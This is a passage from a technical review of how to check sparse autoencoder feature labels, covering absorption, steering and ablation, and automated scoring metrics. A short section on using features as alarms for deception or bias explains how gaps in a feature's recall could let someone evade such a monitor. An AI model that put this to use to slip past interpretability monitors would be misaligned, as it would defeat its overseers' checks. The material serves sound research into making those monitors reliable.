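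The absorption rate on Gemma-2-2B was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same size, with an average of 40 features firing per token. SAEBench's measure can count partial absorption, so 0.49 doesn't necessarily mean that the letter features didn't fire on half the words. Absorption also affects features unrelated to spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, one feature in a dictionary of 300 features fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept both the general feature and the specific ones. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has since extended the first-letter test to families of concepts.

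The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, against 72% for the standard design, and took about 50% longer to train. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes another problem. The smallest nested dictionary has too few features for all the specific concepts, so it mixes parts of them into the general features. This hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder, whereas absorption subtracts the concept from it. Rebalancing the nested errors with a multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than either a standard or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on three measures of feature quality.

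Letting more features fire per token also reduces absorption, but it lowers precision. Reducing absorption doesn't guarantee reliable features in large dictionaries, either. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs still fell as dictionary size grew, although their absorption barely got worse. Either the first-letter test misses much of the absorption, or large dictionaries have some other problem as well.

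Readers comparing papers should check what "absorption" means in each. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for the opposite outcome, where one shared "fruit" feature replaces separate features for apple, banana and pear. Suppose each active feature costs λ, and k of the specific concepts are present. Separate features cost λk. One shared feature costs λ plus the detail it loses, which is α²k if each concept differs from the shared direction by an amount α. The shared feature is cheaper when

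λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three concepts with α = 1, that means any λ above 1.5. Such a shared feature could have perfect recall for "fruit", but the dictionary would have no "apple" feature to test.

### What a missed input counts against

Sometimes the label is wrong. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". If someone labelled the first feature "starts with L", it would miss every word starting with a capital "L", and adding "lowercase" to the label would fix this. The team doesn't consider such splits a problem because people can easily identify both features.

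The feature's failure to fire on "short" is harder to blame on its label. "Starts with S, except 'short'" would be accurate, but a feature may have many such exceptions, and nobody could guess them from the examples. The ablation tests also showed that the model uses the S-direction on "short" as it does on other words. The model therefore has a general concept for which the SAE fails to learn a reliable feature. Bussmann and colleagues blame "myopic training objectives", and the large drop in absorption after they changed the objective supports this explanation. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that only the reconstruction term of the loss is directly linked to the model's behaviour.

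Expecting one feature per human concept may also be a mistake. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle, a simple stand-in for a concept that varies continuously. The SAEs could lower their loss slightly by using many features, each covering a short stretch of the circle. If a model represented the time of day this way, a feature labelled "evening" might stop firing at some point between six and nine o'clock, and rewording the label would not move that boundary to where people expect it. Two features can also divide a concept between them with no visible rule.

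The evidence suggests that the SAE causes the first-letter features to miss cases. The cause is less clear for the 82 well-labelled features with low sensitivity, because the study didn't test whether the model treats the texts they miss like the texts they fire on.

### Using a feature as an alarm

Whoever is to blame, a missed input is costly for someone who uses the feature as an alarm. Chanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about features that are supposed to track bias or deceptive behaviour. For the rivers feature, the choice of threshold looks like this:

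| Alarm sounds above | Alarms | False alarms | River tokens caught | River tokens missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 3 | 320 | 80 | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| 6 | 160 | 10 | 150 | 250 | 38% |
| 9 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 340 | 15% |

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds misses, and no threshold recovers the 100 tokens on which the feature is silent.

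How much those 100 misses matter depends on how they are distributed. If they were random, a document with five river tokens would fail to set off the alarm about once in a thousand times (0.25⁵). But if all 100 were the word "Nile", because a separate Nile feature had absorbed them, a document could mention the Nile on every page without setting off the alarm, and anyone who knew about the gap could exploit it. Recall is 75% in both cases, so a checker should read the missed inputs as well as count them.

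Someone who finds such a gap can set the alarm to trigger on the Nile feature too. But each added feature may cause more false alarms, and Chanin and colleagues warn that many more features may be needed than expected. With enough labelled examples, a linear probe may work better, as it did for detecting first letters.

An alarm for something dangerous may need a recall of at least 99%. To show that with 95% confidence, a checker has to test 299 new inputs and find no misses, and the result holds only for inputs like the ones tested.

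## Checking whether changing the feature changes the output as its label says

A label such as "rivers" can also imply that the feature makes the model write about rivers, or at least treat the text as being about them. Top examples and firing counts can't test this because they only show when the feature fires. Its effect depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers use its output.

The inputs that activate a feature can differ from its effects on the output, even when the two are related. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mainly on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Their blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, adds a feature of Gemma-2-2B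 that fires most strongly on words like "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". The output tokens most associated with it are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The label "events" would fit its inputs, but turning the feature up probably wouldn't produce text about elections.

Some features may have no effect at all. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) used artificial languages with exact grammatical rules and found that most of the features it studied had no causal effect on the model's computation. Its authors expect similar results in natural language, though results from formal languages are weak evidence for that.

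### Removing and raising a feature

Let x be the activations at one layer for one token, fᵢ the value of feature i there, and vᵢ the feature's direction, which is column i of V. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αvᵢ

Researchers usually do this in the residual stream, the running list of activations to which each layer adds its result. To hold the feature at a chosen value m, which they call clamping, they set α = m − fᵢ. Ablation, or removal, is the case m = 0:

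x′ = x − fᵢvᵢ

If the feature has a value of 6, clamping it to 10 adds 4vᵢ, and ablating it subtracts 6vᵢ. Adding the change to x is better than replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction is imperfect and would alter the output by itself.

Ablation tests whether the model relies on the feature in text where the feature is active. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so the prompts have to activate it. Steering tests what effects the feature's direction can have on the output, possibly at activation values that never occur in ordinary text, so a feature can pass one test and fail the other.

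Strengths are hard to compare between papers because papers define them differently. Templeton and colleagues clamped features to multiples of their highest activation. Clamping their transit feature to five times its maximum changed the advice for getting to a nearby shop from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes its strengths in two ways, as a multiple of the feature's existing output and as a number that multiplies the feature's direction. Only the second can raise a feature on a prompt where it doesn't fire, because its existing output there is zero and any multiple of zero is zero.

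The sign of the steering also matters. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched learned directions to known concepts without regard to sign, and its first steering code always pushed in the positive direction. In one case the learned direction pointed opposite to the concept, so steering moved the reconstruction into a range that a ReLU sets to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. If a test shows exactly zero effect, a checker should try the other sign before concluding that the feature does nothing.

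### What to compare the change with

In a hypothetical test, we raise the rivers feature on 100 open-ended prompts, and 60 of the continuations mention a river. We then run the same prompts under three other conditions.

| Condition | Mention a river | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 1 |
| Rivers feature raised | 60 | 6 |
| Random features raised (average of 20) | 5 | 7 |
| "Lakes and canals" feature raised | 45 | 5 |

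The random features show what a disturbance of this size does regardless of its direction. If none of the 20 reaches 60, the result is unlikely to be luck, because a feature no different from the others would rank first among 21 less than 5% of the time. The neighbouring feature is a stricter test. The 15-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points if we treat the two sets as independent, so there is only weak evidence that the feature is for rivers rather than inland water in general.

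Using the same α for every feature doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because a model can be more sensitive to some directions than to others. A fairer comparison adjusts each feature's strength until the output distribution shifts by the same amount. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σₜ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)]

where Q(t) is the probability of next token t without steering and P(t) the probability with it. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and steering changes that to 80% and 20%, D is about 0.19. Gur-Arieh and colleagues match their features this way, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) also compares methods at a matched shift in the output distribution. For ablation, *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compared removing its chosen neurons with removing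 random ones drawn with five different seeds.

Changes that a label doesn't predict also count against the label. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* activates one known concept at a time, removes the matching feature, and compares the drop in that concept with the average change in all the others. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) instead measures how consistent the direction of the effect is across contexts and how far the change spreads to other features. It also tries to forecast both measures from statistics that need no steering, such as how often features fire together. Choosing features this way gave cleaner steering on new contexts, but which of the two measures improved depended on the model. Such forecasts can help choose candidate features, but those features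 still need to be tested.

### Labels written from outputs

An explainer could read a feature's effects instead of its top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first, VocabProj, converts the feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(vᵢ)

One method applies LayerNorm, the rescaling just before the model's output step, to the feature's vector, then multiplies the result by W_U, the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. The explainer then reads the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This takes a single matrix multiplication but ignores every layer between the feature and the output. A second method, TokenChange, clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

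The team ran two tests on thousands of randomly chosen features and neurons. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the team steered the feature on three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths each, and did the same with two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

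The table gives the percentage of labels that passed for SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream and for neurons in a chat version of Llama 3.1.

| Evidence behind the label | Gemma-2 features, input test | Gemma-2 features, output test | Llama 3.1 neurons, input test | Llama 3.1 neurons, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
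| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All the evidence, one new label | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| The three labels joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

The gap between the two tests is clearest for the Llama 3.1 neurons, where labels from top examples passed the input test 86% of the time but did only slightly better than guessing on the output test. For features from SAEs trained on the output of Gemma-2's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that contain its neurons), labels made the same way scored 35.1% on the output test, with a margin of 2.1 points, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

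Combining the evidence usually helped, and for the Gemma-2 features it raised the best score on each test by about 10 points. On the Llama 3.1 neurons, though, VocabProj alone did at least as well on the output test as either combination. For SAE features on Llama 3.1's residual stream, labels from top examples scored 71.8% on the output test, while labels from outputs scored 64.2% with VocabProj and 72.0% with TokenChange. The paper's summary therefore slightly overstates the result when it reports that labels from outputs beat labels from top examples on this test across all models and feature types.

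Neither test is strict. The rivers feature would easily pass the input test, although 70% of its firings have nothing to do with rivers. The output test only requires a label to fit the feature's output better than it fits the output of two unrelated features, so the label "water" would probably pass when tested on a rivers feature. A neighbouring feature would be a better comparison. The team also concedes that the output test is noisy and doesn't separate concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. Each kind of label also has an advantage on the test that most resembles the evidence used to write it.

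The team compared labels from top examples with labels from VocabProj for 100 random features. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, such as events and units of time, and in another 23% the VocabProj label was broader. In the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. The comparison used labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among feature labels in general.

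Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The team took 1,850 Gemma-2-2B features that Neuronpedia's data listed as never firing and generated prompts from their output labels and tokens. With up to 1,600 attempts per feature, they activated 62% of the features on the residual stream but only 9% of those on the MLP blocks. Most of the successful prompts were just the start-of-text marker followed by a single token. Such a prompt shows that the feature can fire but gives little evidence of what it responds to in ordinary text.

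### Steering one feature of Llama 3.1 at a time

Some labels predict the effect well. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, the label "mentions of coffee and related terms" was right when the feature was steered in either direction. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos. With the feature at strength 2, it wrote about coffee, black or with a little milk. At strength −2, it ended a sentence about a Swedish breakfast item from Brazil with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee", then went on to protein and vitamins.

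Other features behaved less predictably as the strength changed:

| Label | Unsteered answer | Answers when steered |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of tennis and related terms" | baseball | soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| "references to the effects of coffee on health" | margarita | coffee at 5, hot tea and then coffee at 6 and 8 |
| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" | hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

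The tennis feature was the only one in its layer with a tennis label. At steering strength 1, the output named soccer as the model's favourite sport and went on to basketball, without mentioning tennis. At strength 2, the output discussed tennis, Serena Williams and Roger Federer before turning to other sports. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt leave open whether the label is inadequate or steering sometimes works indirectly.

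Soccer may also have come up by chance, because Llama 3.1 picked each token partly at random and the published runs all use one random seed. A small disturbance in any direction could switch the model from one popular sport to another. Running the unsteered prompt with 100 seeds would show how often soccer comes up anyway, and adding a random direction of the same size would show whether the tennis feature mattered. The robin result is also ambiguous, because the feature may have nothing to do with pigeons, or strength 10 may have been too weak. Some features in the study had no visible effect below that strength.

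Steering can help choose between two labels. When the team set the feature labelled as covering exposure to hazards to strength −10, the model wrote that a photographer can adjust the "way a picture looks" instead of the "exposure" of an image. That sentence had nothing to do with hazards, so the result supports the plainer label "the word 'exposure'", as the feature's firings did. Three features in different layers share the label "references to coffee" but affect the output differently when steered. The layer accounts for some of this difference, because the team found that steering worked best in the middle of the network, tended to produce chaotic text in early layers, and had little effect in late ones.

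### Showing only the best strength

A paper that reported only strength 2 for the tennis feature, or only strength 5 for coffee and health, would appear to show a clear success, and its readers would not see the soccer or the tea. Showing only top examples makes a feature look clean in the same way, by selecting inputs instead of strengths.

Testing a feature at many strengths creates a multiple comparisons problem too. If a useless feature has a 5% chance of appearing to work at any one strength, and the attempts are independent, trying ten strengths gives a 40% chance of at least one apparent success. Trying all ten on each of five prompts raises that to 92%. Results at neighbouring strengths are usually similar, so the true figures will be lower, but a publisher can still have many results to pick from. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting the result on another helps.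 Publishing the results at every strength is better still, because it shows readers where the effect starts and where the text breaks down.

Capability benchmarks alone can't show whether a steering strength is useful. In Anthropic's follow-up study of steering, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested 29 features and found that strengths between −5 and 5 did not significantly reduce scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt object that the scores may have held up because the features had very little effect. A useful strength must produce the predicted change and keep the text coherent, so a checker needs to measure both on the same runs.

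Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, propose testing a full grid of steering strengths and conditions. The conditions are the single feature, a set of features together, and a matched random direction. They studied features whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning passages in which a chatbot explains that it is only a program. Steering also brought out a second style, which was a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B. Someone who tested only one ordinary strength could have confirmed the label and missed the second style.

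### Averages and single prompts

An average over many prompts is much better evidence than one striking continuation, but it can hide prompts on which the feature does the opposite of what its label predicts. The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives an example from steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect rose smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of the individual questions moved the other way.

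A smooth average can easily come from such a mixture. Suppose each unit of strength raises the probability of the intended answer by 5 points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 5 points on the other 30%. The average rises by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points

per unit. At strength 4 the average is up 8 points, a tidy result, while on three prompts in ten the probability has fallen by 20 points.

In the post's second case, an SAE feature seemed important for a standard task, in which a model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Ablating the feature over the whole dataset supported this. But the feature's activations showed it was involved only when the sentence named the giver first ("When John and Mary went"). A label that mentioned only the task would have been too broad, even though the average effect was real.

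The post is an informal note that shows single prompts for only one dataset, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is. The author recommends reporting the variance next to the average and, in the discussion below the post, warns against searching for subgroups until one explains the variance, because such a search will eventually find something by chance. The share of prompts that moved in the predicted direction is also simple to report, and comparing it with the share for random features shows how much of it is noise. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether a feature's downstream effects are comparable across contexts. Some features may have one reusable effect, others a few related effects, and others effects too varied for any short label to describe.

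### When removing a feature changes little

If ablating the rivers feature doesn't change what the model writes about rivers, the label may be wrong about the effect, or another feature may be producing the same effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated control tasks intact, while suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. Deng, Wan and colleagues, in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also report that some languages have several features that work together. Their main result supports the labels, since removing features tied to one language significantly reduced the model's abilities in that language and left its abilities in other languages almost unaffected.

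Some researchers set a feature to a negative value when setting it to zero has no effect. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell et al. (2024) tried to remove a model's ability to answer certain hazardous biology questions. Setting biology features to zero was ineffective, but negative values worked for some of the questions, with few side effects in other subjects. This supports the claim that the direction can block those answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on the feature to produce them, because an SAE feature never takes a negative value by itself.

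Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, dropped features that scored poorly on a measure of their effect on the output, and steering with the rest worked two to three times better. Poor steering results may therefore come from the choice of features and not from the SAE as a whole. However, the better results aren't evidence that the dropped features were labeled correctly.

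### Using interventions to support safety claims

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that Durmus and colleagues raised a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" and lowered the model's score on a benchmark for social bias, as the label predicts. The team cautioned, however, that features with labels about discrimination may affect discriminatory output without predictably raising or lowering it, so a label can name the right topic without reliably indicating the direction of the effect.

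Changing a feature can also have larger side effects than its label suggests. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* amplified features that mediate refusal, and the model became better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. But its scores fell across several benchmarks, even on harmless inputs. "Refusal" was an accurate label for the intended effect, but someone who tested only harmful prompts would have missed the drop in scores.

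Developers also look for features that cause harmful behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier OpenAI work that compared a model before and after a problematic round of training. The researchers first selected the features whose activations differed most between the two versions. A large difference makes a feature a plausible cause, but the feature may only track a change in the text that the new model writes, so researchers still need to test whether changing the feature changes the behaviour.

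Claims that a model has lost a capability need particular care. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* removed a single French feature from Gemma 3, a later Google model. The model stopped producing French but still understood it, and its MMLU score was unaffected. "Writing in French" would therefore be a better label for that feature than "French", which would be misleading. Similarly, if a developer removes a feature labelled with a dangerous subject, the model may stop writing about the subject but still understand questions about it, and testing only what the model writes won't reveal this.

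## Scoring labels automatically and reading the scores

Checking one feature by reading its firings, collecting new inputs and steering can take hours, and a dictionary may hold hundreds of thousands of features. Most teams therefore have a language model test each label and report the result as a single number. That number depends heavily on which passages the test uses, so the same label can score very well in one test and poorly in another.

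### Simulating a neuron from its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method from which most of these scores descend. Working at OpenAI, they labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 read passages with a neuron's activations and wrote a label. GPT-4 then used the label alone to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some test passages, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real ones a:

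r = Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)²]

where t runs over the tokens and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the simulated values rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 means no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulation that is half the right size throughout still scores 1.

Class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, describe how the team chose its passages. The team gave the explainer the 20 passages, out of 50,000, on which the neuron fired most strongly. Random passages worked badly for scoring because neurons fire rarely, and a polysemantic neuron may have no short label that is right. The team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of top and random passages. In effect, this scores the label as if the meaning behind the neuron's strongest firings were its only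 meaning.

The team also tried a more direct test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is how far the model's output probabilities shift when the neuron's activations are replaced with simulated ones, and D(mean) is how far they shift when the neuron is fixed at its average value. A perfect simulation leaves the probabilities unchanged and scores 1. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which agreed with it reasonably well.

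OpenAI's blog post *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of the 307,200 labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 reached 0.8. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. The team then searched that layer for directions, instead of single neurons, that a label could predict well. These averaged 0.718, better than about 98.5% of neurons. But the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so the higher average is weak evidence that the directions mean anything. Scores also fell sharply when the team labelled the neurons of larger models.

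### An audit of the highest-scoring labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 labels drawn at random from those that scored at least 0.8, which by their count were about 1,700 labels, or 0.6% of the total. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence containing each one, and the team tested whether the neuron fired on those words or phrases. They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest. In a second test, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label.

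On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their labels, and only 50% of the inputs they fired on fit those labels. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. If we instead treat the neuron as a detector of what its label names, as in the rivers example, the names swap, so recall is 64% and precision is 50%. F1, which combines the two, is 0.56 either way. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the labels did carry information. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence and not on "Thursday" in another, and one labelled as responding to four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

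How could labels like these score 0.8? The score came from ten passages, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the label looks right unless a random passage happens to contain "2001". If a share p of passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five does is

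1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is one in a thousand, that is 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to one of the two years in the label.

OpenAI claimed only that, according to GPT-4, a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues applied a harder standard by counting any activation above zero as a firing. Some labels are also too vague to check. More than 30% of the full set contain "related to", and a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark should count. Within the audited group, higher scores did not go with higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow can hide a real relationship.

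The team also tested whether the labels pointed to neurons that affect the output. For example, GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons represents the year, replacing their values with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ranked neurons by how well a label for the concept had scored, then swapped the values of the top few percent, and then of more. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as swapping the values of random neurons. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens worked far better, so some neurons did affect the answer, but ranking by label score missed them. The failure is partly due to labeling neurons individually, since the team found no task on which swapping one neuron's value was enough.

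### What the scorer sees and what it answers

Simulation requires a predicted activation for every token, which is slow and expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) that an SAE feature is silent on nearly all text, so a good label mainly has to distinguish passages where the feature fires from passages where it doesn't. They propose several tests of this, some of which report an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passage where the feature fires gets a higher value than a randomly chosen passage where it doesn't, with ties counting half.

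| Test | What the scorer sees | What it answers | Score for guessing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the label and a passage | an activation for every token | 0 | meanings absent from the sample |
| Detection | the label and whole passages | whether the feature fires anywhere in each | 50% | which token makes it fire |
| Fuzzing | the label and passages with some tokens marked | whether the marked tokens are the right ones | 50% | the context that a common token needs |
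| Embedding | the label and passages, each turned into a list of numbers | how similar they are | AUC of 0.5 | patterns outside the general topic |
| Intervention | text written with and without steering | how much likelier the label becomes | 0 | what makes the feature fire |

The 50% figures assume equal numbers of right and wrong cases. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, but its label is just "the word 'bank'". The label could do well at fuzzing because the marked tokens would fit it. Detection would reveal the error if some of the passages where the feature didn't fire mentioned financial banks. A label that named the right topic but the wrong token could do well at detection but would do badly at fuzzing, which is why Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test.

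A fifth test that compares passages, called surprisal, measures whether the label helps a language model predict the text. If x is a passage, z the label and z₀ a fixed stand-in label, the value of the label for that passage is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

and the score is the AUC of these values. Surprisal agreed least with the other scores.

Intervention scoring works on outputs. The scorer reads text that the model wrote normally and text that it wrote while a feature was steered, and the score is the average of

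log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)

An intervention score of 0.69 means that steering a feature roughly doubles the probability the scorer gives to its label. Strong enough steering can make any model repeat itself, and repeated text is easy to describe, so this test too has to compare features at a matched shift in output probabilities. Features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. For instance, one feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but no simple description of its inputs worked well, and its detection score was 0.6. A low score on inputs can therefore mean that a feature is better described by its effect on the model's output.

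These tests are appealing largely because they are cheaper than simulation. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. Embedding needs only a small model and would cost about $50. Fuzzing scores tracked simulation scores most closely and agreed best with human ratings of the labels.

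### The same label on top firings and on random firings

Only 30% of the invented "rivers" feature's firings are about rivers. Suppose a test has 100 passages, each with a marked token. The feature fires on the marked token in 50 of them and is silent on it in the other 50. A perfect scorer given only the label "rivers" will answer "fires" whenever the marked token is about rivers, and "silent" otherwise.

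If the firing passages are the feature's top examples, nearly all of them are about rivers. Only 100 of the 999,000 silent tokens are about rivers, so the silent passages will almost certainly include none. The scorer gets both halves right and the label scores about 100%. If the firing passages are a random sample of all firings, the scorer is right on 30% of them and still right on all the silent ones:

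score = (30% + 100%) / 2 = 65%

Neither the feature nor the label has changed. A reader might take 65% to mean that the label is right about two thirds of the time, when it is wrong for 70% of the firings. The silent passages are so easy that they contribute 50 points to almost any label. With a perfect scorer and a random sample of firings, we can recover the precision:

precision = 2 × score − 1

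A score of 90% then corresponds to a precision of 80%, and a score of 80% to a precision of 60%. A scorer that misjudges 5% of passages of each kind would give the rivers label a score of 95% on top firings and 63.5% on random ones.

Recall hardly affects the score. If the feature had missed 1,000 river tokens instead of 100, its recall would be 23% instead of 75%. But only 0.1% of the silent tokens would be about rivers, so the score would fall by just 0.05 points. EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, acknowledges that randomly chosen silent passages are weak counterexamples, and expects the problem to grow as larger dictionaries make features more specific. Silent passages about lakes, canals and named rivers would test this label harder.

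Correlation scores can be misleading in the same way. If we record only whether the feature fires and whether a token is about rivers, then for rare events the correlation over a whole corpus is approximately

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

which for the rivers feature is √(0.30 × 0.75), or 0.47. On a handful of top examples mixed with random silent text, it would be close to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this difference for their SAE features. GPT-4 wrote each label from five of the top 20 fragments of text, and GPT-3.5 simulated the feature on five other strong fragments and five random ones. The first five labels in the dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The label that scored −0.11 was "actions performed by a subject or object", and its negative score means that the simulated activations tended to be slightly higher where the real ones were lower. When the team used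 only random fragments, the scores were significantly smaller. The SAE features still beat the alternatives, such as neurons and random directions, especially in early layers, so this result did not depend on top examples.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that random fragments should be the true test if the sample is large. Their sample had 640 tokens, and they expect it to underestimate the correlation, because a feature's strong firings affect the correlation most but are rare and will usually be missing from so few tokens. This is a reason to use more passages, which detection has since made practical.

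The choice of examples also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues wrote one set of labels from top examples and another from examples sampled across the activation range. They tested both on 100 passages where the feature was silent and 100 where it fired, ten from each tenth of the range. Labels from top examples were better at recognising silent passages but scored lower overall, and their performance fell faster as activations got weaker. Labels from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful. A team that used top examples both to write and to test its labels would see neither problem.

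### Checks on the metrics themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 evaluation methods into one framework and proposes two tests of whether a metric gives a lower score when a label gets worse. Both start with a record of which inputs contain the concept the label names. The Missing Labels Test deletes some correct marks from that record, and the Extra Labels Test adds wrong ones. A sound metric's score should fall in both cases.

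Suppose 1,000 tokens in a corpus of a million are marked as containing a concept, and a feature fires with equal strength on exactly those tokens. We either remove half of the marks, or keep them all and mark another 1,000 tokens at random.

| Metric | Correct marks | Half removed | 1,000 wrong ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings that are marked | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of marked tokens that fire | 100% | 100% | 50% |
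| AUC, ranking tokens by activation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation over all tokens | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The AUC barely changes when half of the marks disappear, because the 500 firings that lost their marks are a tiny share of the 999,500 unmarked tokens. The mean activation difference, which is the average activation on marked tokens minus the average on unmarked ones, barely changes for the same reason. Measuring only the share of firings that the label marks has the opposite weakness, because a label that covers every token in the corpus would score 100%.

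*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* finds that AUC, the mean activation difference, tests that use only highly activating inputs, and top-and-random sampling all fail its checks, and concludes that nobody should rely on any of them alone. Top-and-random sampling can make even a sound metric such as correlation unreliable. About 73% of the time, five random passages of 64 tokens would contain none of the 1,000 wrong marks, and the score would stay at 1.

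Embedding and surprisal scores are AUCs too, but they rank passages by how well they match the label rather than by activation. They also use a balanced sample, where errors on passages that activate the feature count for much more. The scores still provide little information about inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature, because a random sample contains so few of them.

### Random baselines

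A metric can pass both checks and still give high scores to features that reveal nothing about what a model has learned. For example, when SAEs are trained on language models with random weights, their features' labels can score surprisingly close to those from a fully trained model. These scores can be correct, because if a feature of a random model fires only on "file", the label "the word 'file'" describes it accurately.

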